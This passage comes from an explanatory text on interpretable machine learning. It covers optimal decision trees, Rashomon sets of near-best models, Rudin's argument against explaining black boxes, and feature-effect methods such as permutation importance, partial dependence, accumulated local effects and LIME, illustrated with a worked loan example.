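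Choosing splits by impurity does not always help. Suppose a lender gets records from two credit bureaus and wants to predict which applications contain a mistake. A mistake is present exactly when one bureau reports late payments and the other does not, a pattern called exclusive or. There are 400 applications, 100 for each combination of reports. High debt is a weak clue, since 60 of the 100 applicants have it in each combination with a mistake, compared with 40 of the 100 in each combination without one.

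Splitting on either bureau's report leaves two groups in which half of the applications contain a mistake, so the impurity stays at 0.5. Splitting on debt lowers it to 0.48, so CART splits on debt first. Within each debt group, neither bureau's report helps on its own, so CART's tree misclassifies 40 percent of the applications if it is limited to two splits per path. The best tree of that depth splits on one bureau's report and then the other's, and makes no errors with four leaves. If CART could make a third split on each path, and kept splitting even when the impurity did not fall, it would also make no errors, but with eight leaves.

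### Searching for the best tree

Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced the first practical algorithm for finding provably optimal trees on yes-or-no features. It minimizes

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of leaves

With λ = 0.01, the best tree in the bureau example scores 0 + 0.04 = 0.04, while CART's split on debt scores 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42.

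There are far too many trees to score one by one. A tree of depth d or less on p features is either a single leaf or a question about one of the p features, followed by two smaller trees on the other p − 1. The number of trees is therefore

T(d, p) = 1 + p × T(d − 1, p − 1)²

with T(0, p) = 1. For depth 4 and 20 features, this gives about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 265 years. (Hu and colleagues print 9.2 × 10²⁸ for this case, but the formula matches their counts only up to depth 3.)

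The search becomes manageable because it splits into smaller problems. As *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) explains, the best tree for a group of examples depends only on the best trees, one level shallower, for the two halves of each possible split. For a group S and a depth limit d,

best(S, d) = the smaller of error(S) + λ and the lowest value, over all features f, of best(S with f, d − 1) + best(S without f, d − 1)

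error(S) is the number of mistakes made by giving everyone in S the same prediction, divided by the total number of training examples. When d is zero, only the first option is available. The algorithm can solve the two sides of a split separately, because questions on one side do not affect the other. It also stores each result, because the same groups recur. Borrowers who share four particular answers form the same group in all 24 possible orders of the questions.

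As in CORELS, lower bounds let the algorithm discard most partial trees without completing them. A group that contains less than a fraction 2λ of the examples is never worth splitting, because a single leaf would misclassify at most half of the group, which is less than λ, and the split adds a penalty of λ. A question that corrects few errors by itself can still belong to the best tree, as the question about the first bureau does. Hu and colleagues proved that at least one of its branches must then split again.

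### What optimal trees gain

For years, studies disagreed about whether optimal trees predict better than greedy ones. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, traced most of the disagreement to whether the greedy trees had the same depth limit as the optimal ones. Across 109 datasets, optimal trees with the same limit as greedy trees were more accurate on new data by 1.3 percentage points at depth 3, 1.6 at depth 4 and 1.7 at depth 5. CART with no depth limit did marginally better than optimal trees of depth 5, but its trees were five times as large.

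The main advantage of optimal trees is their smaller size. On a dataset about electricity prices with 10,000 training examples, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than a hundred. More data did not close the gap. On data generated from a known tree with eight leaves, CART needed 11 leaves to match it. CART trees limited to depth 4, one level deeper than the true tree, levelled off at 98 percent accuracy however many examples they had.

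Critics had also suspected that such a thorough search would cause overfitting. Van der Linden and colleagues found overfitting only in optimal trees whose size had not been tuned. They used datasets with at most 50 features and 100,000 examples, partly to keep the search feasible. With 200 yes-or-no features and a million examples, finding one optimal tree of depth 4 took more than two hours.

### Many trees, nearly equal scores

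An optimal tree may win by a hair. Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set collects those models. For trees, with a tolerance ε that the user chooses, it is

R(ε) = all trees t with score(t) ≤ (1 + ε) × score(best tree)

In the loan data, with λ = 0.01, two trees tie for the best score, 0.255. One splits on late payments first, then on debt only for borrowers who have late payments. The other splits on debt first, then on late payments only for borrowers with high debt. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.268, which also admits two trees with four leaves, each scoring 0.265. The set therefore contains four of the nine possible trees.

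The two best trees predict default only for borrowers with late payments and high debt, but they can assign the same borrower different risks. For example, the tree that splits first on late payments puts an applicant with late payments and low debt in a leaf with only borrowers like her, where the default rate is 30 percent. The other tree groups her with borrowers who have neither problem, and the default rate in that leaf is 20 percent. If the lender refuses anyone above 25 percent, whether she gets the loan depends on which of the two equally good trees the algorithm happens to return.

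One way to cope is to look for decisions that work well under many near-best trees. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (Bonasera and Pisinger, 2026) tests this on restaurant orders. Compared with using the best tree alone, the method cut the average cost of the worst 10 percent of outcomes by 8.3 percent and did not significantly change the overall average.

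### Listing the whole set

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to list every tree in such a set. It searches like an optimal-tree algorithm but discards a partial tree only if its lower bound exceeds the limit for the whole set. Many trees share subtrees, which TreeFARMS stores only once. Even so, a set can be too large to hold in memory. On the COMPAS data, with λ = 0.005 and ε = 0.15, it contained about 10¹² trees, so a user would have to draw a random sample.

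*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduced SORTeD, an algorithm that lists the trees from best to worst. At every split, it keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side and combines them only as needed. If the left subtrees score 0.10 and 0.40 and the right ones 0.10 and 0.32, the best combination scores 0.20 and the next best 0.42. A user can therefore ask for the best thousand trees instead of guessing a tolerance. In the paper's tests, SORTeD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

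Both algorithms find the exact set, but they slow down sharply as features are added. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAXIS, an algorithm that gives up the guarantee of finding every tree. For each possible split, PRAXIS quickly builds one good tree on each side, adds their scores, and drops the split if the total is over the limit. To build each of these trees, it tries every possible first question, completes the rest greedily, and keeps the question with the best result. It then repeats the process further down the tree. This would solve the bureau example, because a greedy algorithm picks the right second question once the first has been chosen correctly.

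Every tree PRAXIS keeps is within the limit. But PRAXIS can drop a split that belongs in the set if the quick tree is worse than the best possible one. The table shows running times with λ = 0.02, ε = 0.03 and a maximum depth of 5. A dash means the algorithm needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
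| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s | 7 s | 0.09 s |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 553 s | 683 s | 0.8 s |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | – | 18 hours | 26 s |
| Customer churn | 5,000 | 472 | – | 34 hours | 35 s |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 11 million | 84 | – | – | 40 min |

TreeFARMS finished on only four of the 24 datasets in the main comparison, although it beat SORTeD on three of those four. Heile and colleagues measured recall, the share of the true set that PRAXIS found, on the 22 datasets where an exact method finished. With λ = 0.02, average recall was 1.000 on 20 of them and at least 0.994 on the other two. With λ = 0.005, which allows larger trees, the lowest average was 0.984. Recall on datasets as large as Higgs is unknown because no exact method has finished on them.

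### Picking a tree from the set

A user can filter the set. Suppose the lender has late-payment records from two bureaus that always agree. With ε = 0.02, the set for the loan data contains four trees, two for each bureau. If the lender wants to stop paying for the second bureau's data, it can keep the two trees that do not use it and lose no accuracy.

If the lender wants to avoid using debt, however, no tree in the set qualifies. The best tree without debt is a single leaf that predicts "no default" for everyone, and its score of 0.335 is 31 percent worse than the best tree's. A single fitted tree would show only that the algorithm had used debt, not that every good tree uses it. Rankings of features by importance can differ between near-best models for the same reason. Dropping a feature also does not remove its influence if other features stand in for it, as a postcode can for race.

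Analysts can apply other requirements, such as fairness, in the same way. Arslan and colleagues took the ten million most accurate trees for a dataset and calculated how much each tree's true positive rate differed between two groups of people. They could then pick trees that were both accurate and fair by that measure. This is easier than building fairness into the training objective. It also shortens a cycle that *Falling Trees* describes as slow, in which an algorithm returns one model, a specialist objects to it, and the analyst changes the settings and tries again.

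### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

If near-best models are so plentiful, a lender or a court may not need a black box. Rudin (2018) made the best-known argument for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it could replace the black box, so any explanation worth having separately must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90 percent of cases is wrong about one in ten, and the person affected cannot tell whether her case is one of them. An explanation can also match the black box's outputs while using different features. Models of reoffending typically use age and criminal history rather than race, but because both correlate with race in American data, an explanation could reproduce many predictions with a rule about race. Rudin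 thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

This is a strong objection to surrogates, but some true statements about a black box do not require one. A lender can tell an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt, and can check this by running the model again with the lower debt. Rudin replies that the smallest change that would alter the decision differs from person to person, and that such statements do not help a judge combine a score with facts left out of the model. COMPAS scores, for example, do not account for how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges do not know this.

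Complicated models also make mistakes in use more likely. COMPAS needs 130 or more answers per form. If clerks mistype 1 percent of them, independently of each other, at least 73 percent of forms contain an error.

She also argues that interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes. She calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, at least for structured data with meaningful features. One of her examples is the three-rule list that matched COMPAS. Another is a 2018 competition in which FICO asked entrants to build a black box for predicting credit default and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and an additive model won one of the prizes. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The team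 could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data, and fixing these errors improved the predictions more than switching algorithms did.

Rudin acknowledged that interpretable models take more computation and more expert time to build. She said in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box.

### Why noise favours simple models

Rudin's general explanation for these examples, which could also be luck, is that if a dataset allows a large and varied Rashomon set, the set probably includes a simple model. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that noise in the outcomes makes these sets large. For example, whether someone reoffends within two years depends on things the data don't record, such as whether she finds a job.

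Suppose noise flips each yes-or-no outcome with probability r. A model that was wrong with probability e is now wrong with probability

e′ = e + r(1 − 2e)

With e = 0.10 and r = 0.2, the measured error becomes 26 percent. The variance of the loss on a single example, e′(1 − e′), rises from 0.09 to 0.19, so an analyst needs about twice as many examples to measure the error as precisely. The differences in error between models also shrink to 1 − 2r times their original size. The gap to a model with an error of 12 percent, for example, falls from 2 points to 1.2. Both effects make good models much harder to tell apart.

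Semenova and colleagues explain how noise in data can lead analysts to simpler models. Noise raises the variance of the loss, which widens the gap between training and test results, especially for flexible models. Analysts see this gap on held-out data and switch to a simpler kind of model. Among simpler models, a larger fraction is close to the best, so an even simpler one may do as well. The researchers proved this last step for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed it on 19 datasets. When they added noise to four real datasets, the tree depth that worked best on held-out data fell.

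Heile and colleagues cite estimates that even large Rashomon sets, the sets of good models, make up only around 10⁻³⁷ percent of all possible trees, so finding a good one takes a careful search.

According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), the theory requires enough noise and a simpler kind of model that can approximate the more complex kind well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives an example outside the theory, in which a complicated function determines the outcomes with no noise. The amount of data also matters, because with millions of examples an analyst can detect small real differences between models despite the noise, and a flexible model can exploit them.

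### Where complex models keep their lead

The case for complex models is clearest for images and language. A short list of conditions on pixels is useless, and no small tree can translate a sentence. Rudin agrees that sparsity makes no sense for pixels, but points to neural networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, such as the head of a particular species. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. They show which parts they matched, but a reader cannot follow how their deep layers calculate the similarity.

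Structured data can hide the same problem, because someone has to produce the meaningful features. The seizure score 2HELPS2B needs only six items, partly because a trained specialist first has to recognise rhythmic discharges in the EEG. Predicting seizures from the raw recording would probably require a neural network, at least to detect the patterns.

Even on ordinary tables, complex models have improved since Rudin wrote. Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) describe tabular foundation models, large networks that learn from huge collections of tables, many of them synthetic. A user gives such a network a table of labelled examples, and it predicts the outcomes for new rows without further training, so there is no separate formula for the lender's data to inspect. The leading foundation models now have much higher Elo ratings than tuned LightGBM, which rates well above additive models.

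However, Elo ratings count wins, and a model can win nearly every time by a margin too small to matter. Readable models are also improving. In *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) built small sets of trees in which no two trees share a variable, and reported accuracy competitive with tuned tree ensembles on 12 clinical datasets. These models have 9 to 87 times fewer conditions for a reviewer to read than XGBoost. The comparison did not include foundation models.

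The size of the gap varies with the data, roughly as the noise theory predicts. In Soegeng and colleagues' tests, a short rule set predicted reoffending as well as a strong neural network did. But even a long rule set was much less accurate than the network at predicting forest cover, where terrain and soil largely determine which trees grow and the dataset has over half a million examples.

Rudin's position is therefore strongest for records about people, with features that specialists chose and outcomes that depend heavily on chance, as in criminal justice and much of medicine. The case for black boxes is strongest for images, sound and text, and for large tables in which the inputs nearly determine the outcome through many interactions. Credit scoring falls between these cases. Interpretable models were competitive in the FICO competition, but a bank with millions of loans could profit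 from a very small improvement. The rules that matched the neural network on credit card defaults were also too long for most people to follow.

Rudin proposed two policies. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The milder rule would be useful whether or not an interpretable model can match the black box on a given dataset, because a court or hospital could see how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing a model it can read. The rule has also become easier to follow, since an analyst can now list nearly all of the best small trees for many tables of ordinary size in under a minute.

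## Probing a whole model by changing its inputs

A lender that keeps its black box can still learn about it by changing the inputs and recording how the outputs change. These methods usually describe the model's behaviour over the whole dataset, though one also draws a curve for each applicant.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance, the measure that Breiman built into random forests, shows how much worse a model predicts when the values of one feature are scrambled. The procedure, as in SLDS-LMU's *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)*, a set of lecture slides, is:

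1. Measure the model's average loss on data with known outcomes.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among the examples and leave the other features alone.
3. Run the same model on the altered data and measure the loss again.
4. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

importance of feature j = average loss with j shuffled − average loss on the real data

Suppose the four kinds of borrower are equally common and default at the rates in the loan model. The model's average squared loss is then 0.1675. When we shuffle late payments, half of the borrowers receive the value they already had. For the others, the prediction moves by 20 points if debt is low and by 50 if it is high, so the loss rises by ½ × (0.2² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.0725. The same calculation for debt gives a rise of 0.0425. The model therefore relies more on late payments than on debt, but these increases do not show whether late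 payments raise or lower the risk.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

A partial dependence plot shows the direction and shape of a feature's effect. The analyst picks a value v, gives it to every example in the dataset, runs the model and averages the predictions. Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ with feature j set to v)

For the loan model, setting L to 0 for everyone gives predictions of 10 percent for half of the applicants and 20 percent for the rest, averaging 15. Setting L to 1 gives 30 and 70, averaging 50. Partial dependence on late payments therefore rises by 35 points. For debt, it rises from 20 to 45, or 25 points. These increases equal the coefficients of the best additive copy and, like them, do not show the interaction.

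Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves leave out the averaging. For each example i, the analyst plots

ICEᵢ(v) = f(xᵢ with feature j set to v)

so the partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves. In the loan model, the line for an applicant with low debt goes from 10 to 30, and the line for one with high debt goes from 20 to 70. Because the slopes differ, the effect of late payments must depend on something else in the model.

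*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these curves with a simulated example in which a feature lowers the outcome by 5 per unit for half of the cases and raises it by 5 per unit for the other half. The partial dependence plot of a boosted tree model trained on the data is nearly flat, as if the feature did not matter, because the opposite effects average out. The ICE plot shows two bundles of lines that cross.

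Such patterns are hard to see among hundreds of curves at different heights, so Goldstein and colleagues also subtract each curve's starting value to make them all begin at zero. They did this for a random forest that predicted Boston house prices. Partial dependence on the homes' age was almost flat, but the centred curves mostly rose in areas where homes had many rooms and fell in the others.

### Applicants who do not exist

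All three methods run the model on inputs that nobody supplied. Suppose now that late payments and high debt always occur together, with half of the applicants having both problems and half having neither. The formula 10 + 60L then gives the same prediction as the loan model for every real applicant:

| Late payments (L) | High debt (D) | Share of applicants | Loan model | Second model, 10 + 60L |
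|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | none | 30% | 70% |
| 0 | 1 | none | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 70% | 70% |

Partial dependence still gives the loan model 35 points for late payments and 25 for debt. For the second model it gives 60 and 0. Both results describe the formulas correctly, but they differ only because of the two middle rows. No applicants fall in those rows, so data on past borrowers can't show which model is right about them.

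A model can predict anything there without losing accuracy. If a third model predicted 0 percent in the second row and 90 percent in the third, partial dependence would fall from 50 percent without late payments to 35 percent with them. A reader would conclude that late payments make applicants safer, although the model predicts a risk of 70 percent for every real applicant with late payments and 10 percent for every other applicant.

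### Experiments with correlated features

This matters even when features are not perfectly tied. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. They also ran simulations with a known right answer, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and the other five had weights between 0 and 1.5.

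When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear regressions. Hooker and Mentch then gave two of the features with weight 1 a correlation of 0.9. For forests and networks, these two ranked above the other three with weight 1, and often above a feature with weight 1.2. The ranking for linear regression did not change.

The explanation is extrapolation, meaning prediction outside the range of the training data. A linear regression extends the same straight line everywhere, which was correct in this simulation. A tree predicts the average of the training examples in a leaf, so when a leaf extends into an empty region, the prediction there comes from examples some distance away. In a simpler test, the outcome depended only on x₁, and x₂ was correlated with x₁ but had no effect. The forests' predictions largely depended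 on x₁ alone within the data, but they also varied with x₂ in the empty corners, so shuffling x₂ made an irrelevant feature look important. The neural networks' predictions in the empty corners instead varied widely from one network to the next.

In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) found a further bias in random forests, whose trees tend to select correlated features more often during training.

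The distortion can be very large on real data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston house prices, and it reached an R-squared of about 0.92 on test data. Shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled data than if it had predicted the average price for every house. Restricting the shuffle to more realistic combinations of features reduced the rise to 0.72. The test score did not reveal the problem because the test data contained none of the impossible neighbourhoods that shuffling created. Importance scores for a random forest on the same data changed much less, so the size of the problem depends on how the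 model extrapolates.

Correlation can also make every feature look unimportant. In scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a random forest diagnoses breast cancer with about 97 percent accuracy, yet shuffling any one feature barely changes the accuracy, because the others carry much the same information. If ten perfectly tied features shared the 60 points of the second loan model equally, shuffling one would raise the loss by only 0.0018, while shuffling all ten together would raise it by 0.18. The example's solution is to group correlated features and keep one from each group. An analyst who cannot retrain the model can shuffle each group as a block.

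### Conditional shuffling and retraining

One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among examples that are similar in the other features. Strobl and colleagues proposed this for random forests, using the trees' split points to decide which examples count as similar. For the loan model, an analyst would shuffle late payments separately within the low-debt and high-debt groups of applicants.

Another way to measure a feature's importance is to remove it, train a new model and see how much accuracy falls. Researchers have adapted this idea to test attributions. Hooker and Mentch also tried shuffling the feature before retraining, which keeps the number of features the same. Unlike in ordinary permutation importance, the new model can learn to ignore the shuffled column.

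Here are the results for the two loan models when late payments and high debt always occur together. Each cell gives the figure for late payments, then the one for debt.

| Measure | Loan model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in partial dependence, in points | 35, 25 | 60, 0 |
| Rise in loss, ordinary shuffle | 0.0725, 0.0425 | 0.18, 0 |
| Rise in loss, conditional shuffle | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
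| Rise in loss, retraining without the feature | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Rise in loss, both features shuffled as a block | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The last three rows agree for the two models because those rows use only combinations that occur. The zeros mean that neither feature adds anything once the other is available, not that the model ignores both. The second model, for example, uses only late payments.

Weaker correlations shrink the scores without reducing them to zero. Zhu and Apley (2025) show this in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* for a linear model whose features have equal variance. If a feature has weight β and a correlation of ρ with one other feature, its conditional importance is proportional to β²(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.9, a feature with a weight of 1 scores 0.19, less than the 0.25 for an independent feature with a weight of 0.5.

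Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. When Borgonovo and colleagues reran Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation, the true conditional importance of the two correlated features was 0.033, compared with 0.167 when they were independent. They treat the lower number as the ground truth. Zhu and Apley consider such reductions as worrying as extrapolation, since the features' weights in the formula have not changed. In effect, 0.033 measures what a feature contributes beyond the one it is correlated with, while 0.167 measures how strongly the formula responds to it. Shapley values involve the same choice between conditional and unconditional sampling.

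*The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* takes the more practical view that high scores for correlated features may be a bias or a benefit, depending on the use. A geneticist may want every marker near a relevant gene to score highly, because the cluster helps locate the gene.

Conditional shuffling and retraining often give similar scores, and Hooker and Mentch proved that for linear models they measure essentially the same quantity, but they suit different purposes. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) distinguishes how much a fixed model relies on a feature from how much the training algorithm relies on it. A lender deciding whether it can stop buying debt records should retrain without them. An applicant who wants to know whether the current model uses her debt learns little from retraining, because it produces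 a different model.

Hooker and Mentch show that shuffling a feature's values can give a very different estimate of its importance from shuffling them and retraining the model. In their random forest, which predicted hourly bike rentals from 14 features, temperature ranked as important under the first method and quite unimportant under the second, probably because other features, such as the season, contain much of the same information.

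Retraining requires training a new model for each feature, and conditional shuffling requires estimating how the features depend on one another. When there are many features, few examples are similar in all the features that aren't being shuffled, so the groups become either tiny or too broad to prevent extrapolation. The estimate can greatly change the result. For the zoning feature in Boston, Borgonovo and colleagues' two methods of restricting the shuffle gave 0.72 and 54. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features*, argue that readers must also be able to understand what the method holds fixed, so they propose shuffling within subgroups.

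### Accumulated local effects

Averaging predictions over real examples only keeps impossible inputs out of a curve, but it mixes a feature's effect with the effects of everything correlated with it. In the loan data with late payments and debt tied together, applicants with late payments have an average predicted risk of 70 percent and the others 10 percent, a difference of 60 points. The same comparison also gives 60 points for debt, even for the second model, which does not use debt.

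Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems. The steps are:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals with about the same number of examples in each.
2. For each example, run the model with the feature moved to the upper end of its interval and again with it moved to the lower end, and subtract.
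3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest, then subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ with feature j = zₖ) − f(xᵢ with feature j = zₖ₋₁)] − constant

The outer sum covers the intervals up to the one that contains v. The inner sum covers the nₖ examples in interval k, which runs from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ.

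Suppose a model computes x₁ + x₂² and the two features are nearly equal in the data. Averaging predictions over real examples gives a curve for x₁ close to x₁ + x₁², which wrongly includes the effect of x₂. In ALE, each example keeps its own x₂, so x₂² cancels in the subtraction, leaving only zₖ − zₖ₋₁. Adding up these differences gives a straight line, which is the correct effect of x₁.

Apley tested this on models trained with 200 examples from the same formula. For a decision tree with 100 leaves, the ALE curves were close to the true effects, but partial dependence was badly off at low values because of the tree's predictions in empty corners. He then added noise and trained a neural network on each of 50 new datasets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to use. ALE also takes less computation, because it needs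 two predictions per example however many intervals there are, whereas partial dependence at 50 values needs 50 per example.

ALE depends on small steps, which a yes-or-no feature does not allow. In the tied loan data, the only possible step in L is between 0 and 1, and it gives every applicant a combination of features that no real applicant has. ALE therefore gives the same results as partial dependence: 35 and 25 points for the loan model, and 60 and 0 for the second model. For features with unordered categories, the analyst must choose an order before computing ALE. Even for numerical features, wide intervals can reach outside the data.

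An ALE curve can also be misread when features interact. Each interval contains different people, so the total rise along the curve may not match the change in any one applicant's prediction. For a model that computes x₁x₂, with both features centred on zero and positively correlated, partial dependence on x₁ is flat but ALE is U-shaped. Because x₂ tends to have the same sign as x₁, raising x₁ tends to lower the prediction when x₁ is negative and raise it when x₁ is positive. The curves differ because partial dependence varies x₁ independently of x₂, while ALE accumulates the effects of small changes among examples that actually occur.

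The two plots often look alike. In his chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, Molnar recommends producing both and, if they agree, reading the partial dependence plot because it is simpler. He also notes that a model's behaviour outside its training data can matter if it will later meet different inputs. If the lender expanded into a region where people with late payments often had low debt, the loan model would put their risk at 30 percent and the second model would put it at 70 percent. The lender's old data could not show which was closer to the truth, but the lender could discover the disagreement before expanding by running both models on hypothetical applicants of this kind.

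## LIME and rule-form explanations of single predictions

Importance scores and averaged curves describe how a model behaves across a dataset, but a refused applicant wants to know about her own case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a small surrogate to the model's behaviour around a single input. They called the method LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It has five steps:

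1. Describe the input as a list of parts, each of which can be present or absent. The parts of a text are its words, and the parts of an image are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts missing. For an image, this means turning the missing patches grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
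5. Fit a linear model with few non-zero coefficients to the outputs, using the presence or absence of each part as the features.

The last step minimizes

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, g is the linear model, z is an altered copy and z′ is its list of ones and zeros. The weights come from a function called the kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D(x, z) is the distance between the original x and the copy, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite if g uses more than K parts, so K is a strict limit on the length of the explanation. Because finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, they select the parts with the lasso and then refit the coefficients without the lasso penalty.

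The parts can differ from the features the model uses. A text classifier may convert words into long lists of numbers that a reader can't interpret, but the explanation still refers to words. The choice of parts also limits what an explanation can express. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole picture.

### The loan model around one applicant

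To explain the prediction for the applicant with late payments and high debt, we can halve a sample's weight for each feature that differs from hers. This corresponds to a kernel width of about 1.2 if the squared distance is the number of differing features. With these weights, the best linear formula is −3.3 + 40L + 30D.

| Late payments (L) | High debt (D) | Weight | Loan model | LIME's formula |
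|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 70% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 30% | 36.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 26.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 10% | −3.3% |

The two rows with high debt have two thirds of the total weight, so the coefficient for late payments is ⅔ × 50 + ⅓ × 20 = 40. With equal weights, the coefficients would be 35 and 25, as in the global surrogate. As the kernel gets narrower, they approach 50 and 40, the effects of removing each of her problems alone. But with those coefficients, the formula gives a risk of −20 percent for someone with neither problem.

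The same halving around an applicant with neither problem gives coefficients of 30 and 20. None of these numbers is wrong, but each describes a particular neighbourhood, and nothing in the loan model determines how large the neighbourhood should be. (One special kernel makes the coefficients equal to Shapley values, another kind of attribution.)

### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models they could interpret directly. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME's explanations recovered over 90 percent of the words the models used. A simpler method, which removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes, did much worse on trees because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's output.

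Ribeiro and colleagues then trained a classifier on a collection of newsgroup posts to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94.0 percent of the held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanations, however, featured words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were from the atheism group. The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many such words, and tested both classifiers on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

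| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

They recruited people online who had basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Each person compared the two classifiers' explanations for a few posts, with at most six words per explanation, and said which classifier would work better in the real world. Most chose the second, although the first had the higher ordinary test score. Most people who saw explanations from the simpler word-removal method also chose correctly, though fewer than with LIME. The experiment is therefore better evidence for showing people the influential words than for LIME's way of finding them.

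Lay users could also improve the first classifier. They marked words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words, then repeated the process twice with new users. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of users' time and produced classifiers that performed much better on the web pages.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

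The change is large for such a small group, but there was no comparison group that looked again without explanations. The flaw was also easy for the method to reveal, since snow fills whole patches of a picture and anyone can recognise it. A model that relied on a subtle combination of features would be a harder test.

### Settings that change the explanation

*Regional Explanations* (2026) describes the kernel width as hard to choose, particularly when there are many features. Gaudel and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, note that the software for tabular data uses a width of 0.75 without explanation. When they reduced it to 0.1 for a wine dataset, every coefficient became zero. A kernel this narrow gives weight only to copies almost identical to the original. Those copies have all their parts, so the fit can't show what happens when a part is missing.

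Less extreme widths can also hide an important feature. For tables, LIME cuts each numerical feature into four bins with equal numbers of training examples, and the linear model uses only whether a copy falls into the same bin as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, calculated what LIME's coefficients would be if the black box were itself linear, using a slightly different measure of distance from the software's. Their formula amounts to

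coefficient = true weight × (average value in the original's bin − average value in the other bins)

where both averages use the kernel's weights. A feature that the model ignores therefore gets a coefficient of about zero, as it should. But the difference in brackets can also be zero, or have the opposite sign from what a reader would expect.

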